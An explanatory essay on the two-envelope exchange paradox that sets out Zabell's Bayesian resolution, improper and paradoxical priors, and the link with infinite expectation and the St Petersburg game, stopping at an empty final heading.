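# Sandy Zabell's Bayesian Resolution of the Two-Envelope Exchange Paradox

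## What is the exchange paradox, and where does Zabell come in?

The exchange paradox, or two-envelope paradox, is a puzzle in probability and decision theory. Someone puts money into two identical envelopes, twice as much into one as into the other, and shuffles them. You take one and may swap it for the other before opening it. A short calculation seems to show that the other envelope is worth 25% more than yours on average, so you should swap. But the same calculation applies after you swap, so you should swap back, and so on forever.

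Sandy Zabell is a mathematician and statistician at Northwestern University who writes on the history and foundations of probability. His 1988 paper "Loss and Gain: The Exchange Paradox" was among the first to give the puzzle a Bayesian treatment, which starts from what a person believes about the money before looking at any of it.

### The argument for swapping

Call the amount in your envelope A and the amount in the other B. The usual argument, which the mathematician Gill (2021), in *Anna Karenina and The Two Envelopes Problem*, lays out in twelve steps, comes down to these:

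1. Your envelope is equally likely to hold the smaller or the larger amount.
2. If A is the smaller amount, the other envelope holds 2A. If A is the larger, the other holds A/2.
3. So B is 2A with probability 1/2 and A/2 with probability 1/2.
4. The average value of B is therefore (1/2)(2A) + (1/2)(A/2) = 5A/4.
5. That is more than A, so you gain on average by swapping.
6. Once you have swapped, the same reasoning applies to the new envelope.

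But the players' positions are symmetric. Norton (1998), in *Where the Sum of Our Expectation Fails Us*, points out that both envelopes reach the players by the same random procedure, and that whatever one player gains from a swap the other loses, so neither can expect an advantage. A simple calculation gives the same result. If X is the smaller amount, your envelope is equally likely to hold X or 2X, which averages 1.5X, and the same is true of the other envelope.

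The symmetry argument settles what to do with a sealed envelope, but it doesn't solve the actual problem, which is to find the wrong step among the six. The economist Barry Nalebuff put the puzzle to the readers of his column, and in 1989 he reported in *The Other Person's Envelope is Always Greener* that the most common reply was some version of this argument. He thought it incomplete because it explains why nobody should trade before looking but doesn't address the reasoning of a player who has looked, found $10, and now expects $12.50 from the other envelope.

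Lawrence Waldman, one of Nalebuff's readers, defended the 25% figure. If the envelopes hold $10 and $20, a swap gives one player a 100% gain and the other a 50% loss, so the average percentage change is a 25% gain, while the average change in dollars is zero. Nalebuff accepted the arithmetic, but it doesn't explain why a player who sees $10 expects to gain $2.50 by swapping.

### An example with two possible pairs

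Suppose you believe that the smaller amount X is either $10 or $20, with probability 1/2 each. These probabilities are your prior, which is what you believe about X before seeing any money. The envelopes then hold either $10 and $20 or $20 and $40, so yours may hold $10, $20 or $40. For each possible amount a, you can calculate the conditional expectation E(B | A = a), which is the average value of B, weighted by probability, given that your envelope holds a.

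| Your envelope holds | Probability | E(B \| A = a) | Average gain from swapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 1/4 | $20 | +$10 |
| $20 | 1/2 | $25 | +$5 |
| $40 | 1/4 | $20 | −$20 |

In the middle row, you hold $20, which is either the larger amount from the first pair or the smaller amount from the second. These are equally likely, so B is $10 or $40 with even odds and averages $25, or 5/4 of what you have. The switching argument is correct here. It fails in the other two rows because $10 can only be the smaller amount and $40 can only be the larger. Weighted by their probabilities, the expected gains from switching in the three rows add up to 2.50 + 2.50 − 5 = 0, as symmetry requires.

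The paradox doesn't require anyone to open an envelope because, as Gill explains, you can imagine looking. If swapping would be favourable whatever amount you imagined finding, you would already know your decision, so you might as well swap with the envelope still sealed. This inference, from "better given each possible amount" to "better without looking", is called dominance reasoning, and it has difficulties of its own. It doesn't apply in the example, because at $40 you would want to keep what you have. The paradox arises only if swapping looks good at every amount.

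### Two readings of the calculation

Much of the disagreement over the paradox comes from an ambiguity in steps 3 and 4. The sum could be meant as either the overall average of B, taken across everything the envelopes might contain, or the conditional expectation E(B | A = a) for a particular amount a. Gill observes that philosophers tend to assume the first and probabilists the second.

One valid way to find the overall average of B is to average it separately over the cases where your envelope is the smaller and the cases where it is the larger, then give each average a weight of one half. Step 4 uses the right weights, but it uses the same symbol A for two different numbers. In the term 2A, A has to mean the average content of your envelope when yours is the smaller, and in the term A/2 it has to mean the average content when yours is the larger. In the example these averages are $15 and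 $30, so the average of B is (1/2)(2 × 15) + (1/2)(30/2) = $22.50, which is also the average of A.

The philosophers Schwitzgebel and Dever (2004) give this diagnosis in *Using Variables Within the Expectation Formula* and turn it into a general rule. A letter can stand for an unknown amount in such a sum if its average is the same in every case the sum distinguishes, and if the payoff in each case is a linear function of it (a multiple of it, plus or minus a constant). X satisfies this rule in the two-envelope game, but A does not.

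Their best illustration doesn't seem paradoxical. An envelope holds an amount C, which is equally likely to be $1, $2, $3 or $4. You may take $3.50 in cash or open the envelope, which pays 2C if C is $1 or $2 and C if it is $3 or $4. You get 2C half the time and C the other half, so opening seems to be worth 1.5C on average, and since C averages $2.50, that makes $3.75. But the four possible payouts are $2, $4, $3 and $4, which average only $3.25. The first calculation is too high because the contents are doubled only when they are small. Likewise, swapping envelopes doubles your money only when you were holding the smaller sum.

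Ackermans (2025) also lists equivocation as one of three faults in the paradoxical arguments. Some versions ignore uncertainty about a unit of measurement, and others rely on an invalid decision rule.

On the second reading, a is a definite amount, say $20, so 2a and a/2 are unambiguous and the mistake must be in the probabilities. Step 3 requires B to be equally likely to be double or half of a, and this must hold for every a if the argument is to recommend swapping whatever the amount. The rules of the game don't include this assumption of even odds at every amount. Shuffling guarantees that your chance of holding the smaller sum is 1/2 for every value of X, but not for every value of A. In the example, the chance is 1 at $10, 1/2 at $20 and 0 at $40. Gill identifies this slip from X to A as the probabilist's version of the error. A Bayesian analysis takes up this reading because the odds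 at each amount depend on the prior.

Schwitzgebel and Dever think it is a mistake to blame the paradox on uneven odds, at least while the envelopes stay closed. They reject an earlier solution by Frank Jackson, Peter Menzies and Graham Oppy, which permits the 5/4 calculation only if the odds are even at every possible amount. Their counterexample uses a coin and two sets of cards. On heads you draw from cards marked 0, 2 and 4 and win half the number in dollars; on tails you draw from cards marked 1 and 3 and win the number plus two. The number on the card shows how the coin landed, so the odds are never even at any number. Yet both sets average 2, and a calculation that uses one variable for the number on the card in both cases gives the correct value of the bet, $2.50.

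The example shows that an overall average can be correct even when the odds are uneven, but it doesn't help someone who has seen the card. A player who draws a 4 knows that the coin fell heads and that the prize is $2, yet the formula that worked for the average, three quarters of the number plus one, gives $4. The counterexample therefore applies only to the first reading. A player who reasons from a known amount, as Nalebuff's players do, still has to use the right odds for that amount.

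Gill finds the philosophers' reading "very far fetched" but doesn't think the argument's wording is enough to settle the matter. Either the averages or the weights are wrong, but not both. Either mistake comes from treating the amount in your envelope and whether it is the smaller one as independent, when each is evidence about the other.

### When the coin comes after the filling

The 25% expected gain is real in a similar game, Nalebuff's main version, which has two players, Ali and Baba. You put some money in an envelope and give it to Ali. Then you secretly toss a coin and put double that amount in a second envelope if it's heads, or half if it's tails, and give that envelope to Baba.

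Ali finds $10 and reasons that Baba is equally likely to have $5 or $20. She is right, because the coin and the amount in her envelope had no influence on each other. The same holds for any other amount, so she doesn't need to look. If she can exchange her envelope for Baba's, she gains 25% on average. Schwitzgebel and Dever describe effectively the same bet, in which you may keep the contents of one sealed envelope or stake them on a coin at double or half. They endorse the calculation that staking the contents returns 1.25 times their value on average.

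Baba cannot copy her reasoning. Suppose that Ali's envelope always holds $10. Baba then has $5 or $20, an average of $12.50, and by swapping he would get $10, a loss of 20%. (Nalebuff adds a complication: in his game both players must agree to a trade, and Ali's 25% depends on Baba agreeing every time. If Baba refuses whenever he has the $20, Ali only ever gets the $5.)

In both games one envelope holds twice as much as the other, and a player who knew only that could not tell which game she was playing. The games differ because the coin in Ali's game is independent of A, the amount in her own envelope, while the shuffle in the original game is independent of X. The switching argument is correct for Ali but misapplied to a player in the original game.

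### From neckties to envelopes

In the early 1940s the Belgian mathematician Maurice Kraitchik published an earlier version of the puzzle, with neckties instead of envelopes. Two people each claim to have the finer necktie. A third person judges, and the winner must give his tie to the loser as consolation. Each reasons that he may lose a tie whose worth he knows, but may also win a better one, so the bet favours him. Kraitchik restated the puzzle with purses of pennies and showed that the game was fair if the number of pennies in each purse had a fixed upper limit and all cases were equally likely. He responded to the players' reasoning by advising against trying to estimate the probability.

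J. E. Littlewood's 1953 miscellany includes a version of the paradox that he credited to the physicist Erwin Schrödinger. An infinite pack contains one card with 0 on one side and 1 on the other, ten cards with 1 and 2, a hundred with 2 and 3, and so on. Someone draws a card and holds it up between two players, and whoever sees the higher number wins. A player who sees a 2 reasons that ten cards pair it with a 1 and a hundred pair it with a 3, so the chance of winning is only one in eleven. The opponent reasons the same way, so both would rather have the other side of the card. Littlewood called the pack a "monstrous hypothesis". It is an early example of an improper prior, a set of weights that is not a probability distribution because its total is infinite.

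Martin Gardner replaced the purses with wallets in his 1982 book *Aha! Gotcha* and admitted that he could find no simple way to say what was wrong with the players' reasoning.

The envelope version of the puzzle appeared in 1988. According to Gill, Zabell heard it from Steve Budrys of the Odesta corporation, discussed it with many other people, and named the whole family of such puzzles the "exchange paradox". Zabell told it to the economist Hal Varian, and Varian told Nalebuff, whose column brought it to economists. In Zabell's set-up, a third person fills the two envelopes and hands one to each of two players. Zabell doesn't say at first that this person hands them out at random, so the players' beliefs about that person's habits ought to affect what they do. He then concentrates on the symmetric case, in which the third person is a neutral referee.

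"Loss and Gain", a four-page comment on a paper by the statistician Bruce Hill, appeared in the proceedings of the third Valencia meeting on Bayesian statistics. It probably appeared there because of its connection to a model Hill had proposed for predicting the next observation from a few earlier ones when one knows very little else. As Lane and Sudderth (1978) describe the model in *Diffuse Models for Sampling and Predictive Inference*, the next observation is equally likely to fall in any of the intervals that the earlier ones mark out. After a single observation there are two intervals, one below it and one above it, so the second value is equally likely to be smaller or larger than the first, whatever the first was. The same holds if the values are sums of money.

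Nalebuff credits Zabell with the first solution of the paradox. Zabell argues that a player isn't justified in assuming that gain and loss are equally likely regardless of the amount found in the envelope.

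## Why can the odds not be even at every amount?

Zabell objects to assuming even odds at every amount because a short proof shows that no proper prior (one whose probabilities add up to 1) makes B equally likely to be 2a or a/2 for every amount a that your envelope might hold.

### The proof for amounts that double

Suppose the possible amounts form an endless grid of doublings: 25 cents, 50 cents, $1, $2, $4 and so on, in both directions. Write q(x) for your prior probability that X, the smaller amount, equals x. Your envelope can come to hold a in two ways:

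- X is a, and the shuffle gave you the smaller amount. This has probability q(a)/2.
- X is a/2, and the shuffle gave you the larger amount. This has probability q(a/2)/2.

Bayes' rule, which turns a prior into revised probabilities once you have evidence, compares the first of these with their total:

P(a is the smaller amount | A = a) = q(a) / (q(a) + q(a/2))

The factors of 1/2 from the shuffle cancel, so the odds at an amount a depend only on the prior. In the earlier example, where X was $10 or $20 with equal probability, an envelope with $20 has even odds of being the smaller or the larger because q(20) = q(10). An envelope with $40 can't be the smaller because q(40) = 0.

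The fraction equals 1/2 only if q(a) = q(a/2). If the odds are even at every amount, then q(2) = q(1), q(4) = q(2), and so on, so every amount on the grid has the same probability c. These probabilities must add up to 1, but no value of c makes them do so. If c is zero, the total is zero. If c is positive, the total exceeds 1 once enough amounts are included. For example, if c is one in a million, the probabilities of the first million and one amounts add up to more than 1. Equal weights on an endless grid are therefore an improper prior, and the switching argument depends on them.

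The argument fails whether or not there is a maximum amount of money. A maximum makes the failure easy to find, since anyone holding more than the largest possible value of X must have the larger amount. Without a maximum, every sum on the grid can have some chance, however small, but the probabilities still have to shrink eventually. Wherever q(a) is less than q(a/2), your envelope is more likely to be the larger one.

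The proof rules out only odds that are exactly even at every amount. Swapping can be worthwhile at odds somewhat worse than even, and some proper priors favour it at every amount.

### Ten equally likely amounts

A longer list of amounts shows what happens to the 25% gain. Suppose X is equally likely to be any of the ten amounts $1, $2, $4 and so on up to $512.

| Your envelope holds | Probability | Average gain from swapping | Contribution to the overall average |
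|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 1/20 | +$1 | +$0.05 |
| $2, $4, ..., $512 | 1/10 each | +25% of the amount | +$25.55 |
| $1,024 | 1/20 | −$512 | −$25.60 |

The switching argument is correct at nine of the eleven amounts, and at $1 it understates the gain, because the other envelope certainly holds $2. Swapping is a mistake only at $1,024, which turns up once in twenty games. The $512 loss there averages 512/20 = $25.60 per game, which cancels the average gains from all the other amounts.

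Gains and losses still cancel on a longer list. With twenty equally likely amounts, the top envelope holds $1,048,576 and turns up only once in forty games, but swapping it loses $524,288. That is an average loss of about $13,107 per game, which again equals the combined gains from all the other amounts. As the list grows, the top envelope turns up less often, but swapping it loses more. An endless list would have no top amount, but no probability distribution can make all its amounts equally likely.

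### Any two unequal amounts

Gill proves a more general result that doesn't require one amount to be double the other. If two random amounts A and B are never equal, and their joint distribution is symmetric, so that swapping the labels changes no probabilities, then the value of A cannot be independent of whether A is the smaller amount.

Suppose that A and B have finite averages. In the cases where A is larger than B, the average of A is above the average of B. By symmetry, the average of B in those cases equals the average of A in the cases where A is smaller. So A has a higher average when it is the larger amount than when it is the smaller. If A were independent of which amount is larger, these two averages would be equal. Independence is symmetric, so the chance that you hold the smaller amount must also vary with A.

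For the remaining distributions, whose averages are infinite, Gill applies a function that always rises but stays within fixed limits, such as the arctangent. For sums of money, A/(1 + A) would also work. It turns $1 into 1/2 and $9 into 9/10, and never reaches 1. The transformed amounts have finite averages, and since the function preserves their order, the same proof applies. This step requires a proper prior, because a bounded quantity always has a finite average under a probability distribution but may not when the weights have an infinite total.

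The theorem also covers the symmetric versions of the necktie and wallet puzzles. The owner of a tie may be right that he is as likely to win as to lose overall, but the odds can't be even at every price his tie might have. Gill complains that earlier writers explained such puzzles by working through one example, which left readers unsure whether the explanation applied to others. He credits Samet, Samet and Schmeidler with a related theorem from 2004 that drops the symmetry assumption and has a weaker conclusion.

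The chance of holding the smaller amount need not fall steadily as the amount rises. For example, if the smaller amount, X, is $1 with probability 0.4, $2 with probability 0.1 and $4 with probability 0.5, an envelope with $2 is the smaller one 20% of the time, while an envelope with $4 is the smaller one 83% of the time. Gill proves the weaker result that, for any cut-off, the chance that yours is the smaller averages at least 1/2 over amounts below the cut-off and at most 1/2 over amounts at or above it. With a cut-off of $4 in this example, the averages are about 56% and 45%.

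### Which prior would make the odds even?

If the possible amounts lie on a doubling grid, the switching argument assumes a uniform prior, with every sum equally likely, because the grid contains only doublings. Many accounts describe the argument this way, but the description is wrong if X can be any positive amount.

For a continuous range of amounts, the prior is a density f, and the chance that X falls in a narrow range is the density there multiplied by the width of the range. Suppose your envelope holds between $100 and $101. If that is the smaller amount, X is also between $100 and $101, a range one dollar wide. If it is the larger, X is between $50 and $50.50, a range of only fifty cents. The chance that a is the smaller amount is therefore

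f(a) / (f(a) + f(a/2)/2)

The extra factor of 1/2 makes a large difference. Vázquez (2012), in *The two envelopes probability paradox*, derives the conditional expectations for several densities with the factor included:

| Density of X | Chance that a is the smaller amount | E(B \| A = a) |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 2/3 | 1.5a |
| Proportional to 1/x | 1/2 | 1.25a |
| Proportional to 1/x² | 1/3 | a |

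None of these densities is proper over all positive amounts, so the table applies to versions cut off at some minimum or maximum, and only to amounts away from the cutoffs. With a flat density, swapping gains 50% on average, more than the 25% in the original argument. That 25% comes from the log-uniform prior, whose density is proportional to 1/x. It gives the range from $1 to $2 the same weight as $2 to $4 or $512 to $1,024. The density 1/x² would make you indifferent to swapping, but Vázquez can think of no physical argument for it.

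Under a flat prior over whole numbers of dollars, the odds depend on whether your envelope holds an odd or an even number. An odd number must be the smaller amount, because half of an odd number isn't a whole number. An even number below the maximum is equally likely to be the smaller or the larger amount. Even amounts turn up twice as often as odd ones, because they can arise in two ways instead of one. Averaged over odd and even amounts, the chance of holding the smaller amount is therefore 2/3, which agrees with the flat density.

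The factor is easy to miss. Gill asks why so many well-known authors concluded that X must be uniform, when in fact the logarithm of X must be. Yet in one of his own examples he gives even odds for a continuous flat prior, where the correct probability is 2/3.

Gill also works out every set of weights that would produce even odds. You can spread the weight between $1 and $2 however you like, provided you repeat the same pattern, scaled to fit, from $2 to $4 and in every other interval between doublings. The doubling grid is the extreme case, with all the weight at one point in each interval. The log-uniform prior is the only one that would still give even odds if the larger envelope held three times the smaller amount, or any other multiple.

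### How close can a proper prior come?

Cutting off the log-uniform prior at both ends makes it proper. Vázquez simulated a million games with X between 1 and 100. When the player's envelope held less than 2, the other held twice as much. Between 2 and 100, the other envelope averaged 1.25 times as much, and above 100 it always held half. The last case happens only about 7.5% of the time, but its losses cancel the gains from the other two.

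A wider range makes the exceptions rarer. The probability of finding an amount at which the odds aren't even is 1 divided by the number of doublings between the minimum and the maximum. If X could be anything from one cent to a million dollars, there are about 27 doublings, so the odds would be even in roughly 96% of games. Gill therefore considers it a "cheap way out" to dismiss the switching argument just because the log-uniform prior is improper. Someone who knows almost nothing about the money could have a proper prior as close to the log-uniform one as you like.

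He is right that the impossibility proof doesn't refute a player who claims only that the odds are nearly always close to even. But she can't conclude that swapping gains 25% overall, because the rare exceptions include the largest amounts, where swapping loses the most. She also has to spread her prior very thinly. Gill proves that as the odds approach evenness, the probability that X lies between any one power of 2 and the next must shrink towards zero.

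Under a flat prior, where the smaller amount X is equally likely to be anything up to $1,000, you hold more than $1,000 a quarter of the time and are certain to lose by swapping. Below $1,000, swapping gains 50% on average. The average gain below $1,000 and the average loss above it each contribute $187.50 per game, so they cancel. Raising the maximum to a million dollars increases the sums but leaves the probability of certain loss at a quarter. Vázquez points out that a calculation that starts with an infinite maximum leaves out the region where swapping always loses.

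### Is an improper prior always a mistake?

Ronald Christensen and Jessica Utts gave the best-known statement of the Bayesian diagnosis in their 1992 article "Bayesian Resolution of the 'Exchange Paradox'". They traced the paradox to an improper "noninformative" prior, one chosen to represent a lack of information, and wrote that it "reaffirms the dangers of blindly using such priors". *The American Statistician*, which published the article, printed several comments on it over the next four years, the last by N. M. Blachman, Christensen and Utts.

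According to Vázquez, their calculation left out the factor of 1/2 for continuous amounts. Without it, the log-uniform prior appears to make a player indifferent to swapping, and the flat prior appears to produce the 25% gain. The correction changes which prior produces the 25% gain, but their warning still holds because both priors are improper and both make swapping favorable at every amount.

The warning still leaves room for improper priors, which statisticians often use. With plenty of data, the choice of prior usually matters little, but a player in the envelope game has only one observation, so the probabilities depend almost entirely on the prior. That one observation also doesn't reveal that the prior is improper. Once you know that A is $20, the log-uniform prior gives ordinary probabilities of 1/2 for $10 and 1/2 for $40. The problem appears only when you try to combine the results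 for all possible amounts.

Vázquez, a physicist, defends improper distributions by comparing them with the plane waves of quantum mechanics, which spread uniformly over all space and still give useful answers. His rule is to start with a proper distribution, do the calculation, and then widen the limits indefinitely, accepting the result only if it makes sense. The order of these steps matters for the envelopes. With any finite limits, however wide, the overall gain from swapping is zero. If you remove the limits before averaging, you leave out the top amounts, where the losses occur, and swapping seems to gain 25% at every amount.

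### Symmetry and ignorance

The argument for the log-uniform prior sounds reasonable. If you know nothing about X, you also know nothing about 2X, or about the same sum in another currency, so your prior shouldn't change when you multiply every amount by a constant. Only the log-uniform density, which is proportional to 1/x, meets this condition for every constant. Vázquez calls it the Jeffreys prior, after Harold Jeffreys, who used such rules to choose priors when he lacked information.

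Zabell's essay "Symmetry and Its Discontents", also from 1988, examines this kind of reasoning more broadly, using historical examples to show how symmetry arguments in probability can go wrong. Lomas (2006), in a review of the later collection that shares the essay's title, picks out Zabell's discussion of exchangeability. Zabell points out that if you regard all sequences of successes and failures with the same number of successes as equally likely, you are committed to expecting that a frequency you see in the early trials will roughly continue in later ones, even though the assumption may look like a modest admission that you know nothing about their order.

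Zabell concludes that symmetry assumptions must be "tested in terms of the particular inferences they give rise to". He adds that this is hard to do in the abstract, because an inference is reasonable or unreasonable only in a particular situation. The seemingly neutral assumption that double and half are equally likely at every amount fails this test. It implies that X is as likely to lie between a trillion and two trillion dollars as between $10 and $20, which few people would accept about money in an envelope.

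Ignorance doesn't determine a single prior either. A player who treats every dollar amount alike gets a flat density and expects 1.5a from the other envelope, while one who treats every doubling alike expects 1.25a. Both could say they know nothing about the money. To choose between their priors, you would need to know something about who filled the envelopes and how much they could afford.

### Can a different theory of probability allow it?

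Bruce Hill's prediction model has the same difficulty, because it gives even odds that a second value is higher or lower than the first, whatever the first was. Lane and Sudderth report that Hill had shown that no countably additive distribution fits the model, even after a single observation. Countable additivity is the standard rule that the probabilities of an infinite list of separate cases add up to the probability that one of them occurs.

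The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti rejected that rule and required probabilities to add up only over finitely many cases. Lane and Sudderth prove that Hill's model is then possible for any number of observations, and a uniform distribution over an endless grid of doublings becomes possible too. The whole grid has probability 1, but each amount and any finite stretch of the grid have probability zero. The player must therefore assign probability zero to finding between one cent and a trillion dollars. She also can no longer assume that averaging over infinitely many cases is valid. Suppose you and a friend each draw a whole number independently from a uniform distribution of this kind. Whatever number you draw, only finitely many are lower or equal, so your friend's is higher with probability 1. Your friend can say the same about yours, whatever she draws, but you can't both have the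 lower number. Finite additivity thus permits even odds at every amount, but it removes the usual justification for inferring from them that you should swap a sealed envelope.

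## Can a proper prior still favour switching at every amount?

Zabell's objection, as Nalebuff reports it, rules out only the assumption that, whatever amount you find, the other envelope is equally likely to hold twice or half as much. Some proper priors still favour switching at every amount. Doubling your money gains more than halving it loses, so switching can raise your expected amount even when halving is more likely. Nalebuff doesn't credit Zabell with the stronger, false claim that a proper prior removes the paradox.

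### The break-even chance

Suppose your envelope holds a, and p is the chance that this is the smaller amount. Then

E(B | A = a) = p(2a) + (1 − p)(a/2) = a(1 + 3p)/2

The expected amount from switching equals a when p is 1/3 and is greater than a when p is higher. With $20 in hand and p at 1/3, you would gain $20 one time in three and lose $10 two times in three, so on average you would break even.

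On a doubling grid, p is q(a) / (q(a) + q(a/2)), where q(x) is the prior probability that X = x. This fraction exceeds 1/3 when q(a) is more than half of q(a/2), so a prior favours swapping at every amount if each probability on the grid is more than half the one before. If there is a lowest amount, swapping there always doubles your money. Probabilities that shrink by a third at each step meet this condition and, unlike the equal probabilities that even odds require, can add up to 1.

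### Broome's doubling prior

The philosopher John Broome (1995), in *The two-envelope paradox*, described proper priors of this kind, which he called paradoxical. In the simpler of his two examples, the smaller amount, X, is 2^n dollars with probability 2^n/3^(n+1), for n = 0, 1, 2, …. X is $1 with probability 1/3, $2 with probability 2/9, $4 with probability 4/27, and so on. Each probability is 2/3 of the one before, so they sum to (1/3)/(1 − 2/3) = 1. You could produce this prior by tossing a weighted coin that lands heads a third of the time, starting at $1 and doubling the sum for every tails until the first heads.

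Suppose you find $8. Either X is $8, which has prior probability 8/81, or X is $4, which has prior probability 12/81. The odds are 8 to 12, so the other envelope holds $16 with probability 2/5 and $4 with probability 3/5. The expected amount in it is $6.40 + $2.40 = $8.80.

| Your envelope holds | Probability | Chance that B is double | E(B \| A = a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 1/6 | 1 | $2.00 |
| $2 | 5/18 | 2/5 | $2.20 |
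| $4 | 5/27 | 2/5 | $4.40 |
| $8 | 10/81 | 2/5 | $8.80 |

E(B | A = a) = 11a/10 at every amount above $1. (Gill uses the same prior and gets the same average, but his draft misprints the chance of doubling as 3/5, which is the chance of halving.) Swapping has the higher expectation at every amount, although it is more likely to lose money than to gain it at every amount except $1.

Nalebuff had published a similar prior in 1989. His amounts are also $1, $2, $4 and so on, and each probability is 1/√2, or about 71%, of the one before. A player with $8 has to compare the neighbouring pairs that start at $4 and $8. The chance of doubling is then about 41% and swapping gains about 12% on average, so this prior is already paradoxical. Nalebuff instead compared probabilities two steps apart on the list, so he believed that the chance of doubling was one in three and that both players were exactly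 indifferent. He thought they would both want to trade if the probabilities fell slightly more slowly.

When each probability is r times the one before it, the average gain from switching at every amount above the lowest is (2r − 1)/(2 + 2r) of what you hold. That is 10% for Broome's ratio of 2/3, 21% for a ratio of 0.9 and 24.6% for 0.99. A proper prior can't produce the original 25% at every amount, but it can come as close as you like.

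### Continuous amounts

If X can be any positive amount, the extra factor of 1/2 in the odds means that you break even when the density at a is a quarter of the density at a/2, as it is when the density is proportional to 1/x². A density that falls more slowly than 1/x² favours swapping, and one that falls faster than 1/x can be proper if it starts at a positive minimum. A power of x between these two can therefore give a proper prior that favours swapping at every amount.

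Castell and Batens missed this in a 1994 article in *Analysis*, which offered a proof that only an improper prior could generate the paradox. In *The Two-Envelope Paradox*, the philosopher David Chalmers (1994) traced their mistake to the missing factor. Without it, the density at a would have to be more than half the density at a/2, and no proper density can satisfy this condition at every amount. Chalmers's counterexample is a density proportional to x^(−1.5), cut off below some minimum. Swapping gains about 12% on average at any amount at least twice the minimum, and below that it always doubles the amount. The 12% matches the corrected figure for Nalebuff's prior because in both cases the probability falls by a factor of √2 with each doubling.

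Broome's second example, as the online essay *Two Envelope Paradox Solution* describes it, has the density 1/(x + 1)² over all positive amounts. The chance that X is greater than x is then 1/(x + 1), so the total probability is 1, and X is below $1 half the time. Putting this density into the formula for the odds gives

P(a is the smaller amount | A = a) = (a + 2)² / (3a² + 8a + 6)

The chance that the other envelope holds the larger amount is close to 2/3 for very small amounts and falls towards 1/3 without reaching it, so swapping always has the higher expectation. The average gain is 29 cents at $1, 60 cents at $10 and 66 cents at $100, and it never exceeds two thirds of a dollar. Under the doubling prior, by contrast, the gain stays at 10% of the amount, however large that amount is.

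### Why the expectation has to be infinite

All of these priors have infinite expectation, meaning that the probability-weighted average of the amounts is infinite even though every possible amount is finite. In Broome's doubling prior, the possible values of X contribute 1 × 1/3, 2 × 2/9, 4 × 4/27 and so on to the average. Each contribution is a third larger than the last, so their sum is infinite.

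Under every paradoxical prior, E(A) must be infinite. If E(A) were finite, E(B) would be the same number, because the shuffle treats the envelopes alike. But if E(B | A = a) − a is positive at every a, its average over all the values of A must also be positive. That average is E(B) − E(A), so E(B) would be greater than E(A), which contradicts their equality. If both expectations are infinite, no contradiction follows, because infinity minus infinity isn't a definite number.

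On a doubling grid, each amount is twice the one before. If each probability is more than half the one before, the product of amount and probability rises at every step. The expected amount is the sum of these products over infinitely many steps, so it is infinite.

Three priors on $1, $2, $4 and so on, each with a constant ratio between neighbouring probabilities, show where the boundary lies:

| Ratio | Chance of doubling above $1 | E(B \| A = a) above $1 | E(A) |
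|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/4 | 7a/8 | $3 |
| 1/2 | 1/3 | a | Infinite |
| 2/3 | 2/5 | 11a/10 | Infinite |

With a ratio of 1/3, swapping loses on average at every amount above $1, even though there is no maximum. In the middle row, the expectation is infinite but a player with more than $1 is indifferent, so infinite expectation doesn't guarantee a paradox. Swapping can even be unfavourable at some amounts when the expectation is infinite. If you removed the pair $4 and $8 from Broome's prior and rescaled the remaining probabilities, the expectation would still be infinite, but a player who found $4 would be certain to lose by swapping.

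In *The Two-envelope Paradox*, the philosophers Clark and Shackel consider a prior with no maximum and a finite expectation. X is $1 with probability 1/2, $2 with probability 1/3, $4 with probability 1/9, and each later probability is a third of the one before. Swapping is favourable at $1 and $2 and unfavourable at every larger amount. Weighted by probability, the two gains are 1/4 and 1/12 of a dollar, which add up to 1/3. The losses are 1/9, 2/27, 4/81 and so on, which also add up to 1/3.

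They also show what happens to this cancellation when the expectation is infinite. If you add up the average gains for every amount from $1 to some cut-off, the $4 you gain by swapping $4 for $8 cancels the $4 you lose by swapping $8 for $4, as do the gain and loss for every other pair up to the cut-off. This leaves only the gain from swapping the cut-off amount for its double, because the matching loss lies beyond the cut-off. With a finite expectation, this remainder shrinks to zero as the cut-off rises. Under Broome's doubling prior, it grows by a third each time the cut-off doubles, from 17 cents at $1 to 22 cents at $2 and 30 cents at $4.

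### The St Petersburg game

Broome connected his priors with the St Petersburg paradox, a much older puzzle about infinite expectation. In one version, you toss a fair coin until it lands heads. The prize starts at $1 and doubles each time the coin lands tails, so you win $1 with probability 1/2, $2 with probability 1/4, $4 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possible prize adds 50 cents to the average, so the average is infinite. If you judge the game by its average, you should give up any sum you own for one play, although you would win more than $4 only one time in eight.

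If the smaller amount in the envelopes is the prize from a St. Petersburg game, the prior has ratio 1/2, which is exactly on the boundary for favouring a swap. Broome weights the coin to land tails two thirds of the time, and this makes swapping favourable at every amount.

Nalebuff took the connection as a reason to reject such priors. He argued that if the game had infinite expected utility, each player should pay an arbitrarily high price for an arbitrarily small chance of getting what is in the envelope, which he called nonsensical. (Utility measures how much an outcome is worth to a person, which needn't be proportional to the money.) He also extended the result to players who don't value every dollar equally. If both players always want to trade, their expected utility must be unbounded, so an upper limit on utility would prevent the paradox.

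Some kinds of caution would prevent the puzzle even without a limit on utility. If losing half your money is as bad for you as doubling it is good, you would favour swapping only at better than even odds of doubling, and no proper prior gives you those odds at every amount. But the puzzle returns if the envelopes hold units of utility instead of dollars, one with twice as many as the other, and there is no limit on how many there can be.

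Gill thinks that dismissing infinite expectations is too easy a response, because scientists often approximate real distributions with ones that have infinite expectations. He also points out that the problem arises before the expectation becomes infinite. Suppose you stop Broome's list at 2^40 dollars, or about $1.1 trillion, which excludes a total probability of about one in 17 million. Swapping now loses on average only if you hold the top amount of $2.2 trillion, which happens about once in 66 million games. X is $1 or $2 more than half the time, but its expectation is about $133,000. Its average over a thousand games would almost always be far lower. Gill concludes that expected value is no guide to decisions in such a case. This explains why a player shouldn't count on the 10% gain, but not how she should decide whether to swap when she finds $8.

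In 1994 Chalmers thought that infinite expectation was enough to resolve the paradox. If E(A) and E(B) are both infinite, each can be 1.12 times the other without contradiction. He called the remaining result "merely counterintuitive", since any finite amount is disappointing when the expectation is infinite.

A player who finds $8 is still comparing it with a finite expectation, since the other envelope holds $4 or $16 and averages $8.80. *Two Envelope Paradox Solution* also gives a case in which infinite expectations don't affect the choice. Suppose you may take either the first or the second amount from a pair that could be $1 and $3, $10 and $30, $100 and $300, and so on. The second is the better choice even if both have infinite expectation, because it is always three times the first.

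Broome held in 1995 that nobody had solved the paradox satisfactorily. He was answering the suggestion that it can't arise for a Bayesian who has a prior over the sums in the envelopes. His players have a proper prior of this kind and use the correct odds at every amount, yet each still expects to gain by swapping. Chalmers later came to a similar view of his own solution, writing in a note added to his unpublished 1994 paper that it resolves the "numerical" paradox about the expectations but not the "decision-theoretic" one about what to do.

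## If every amount favours switching, why not switch unopened envelopes?

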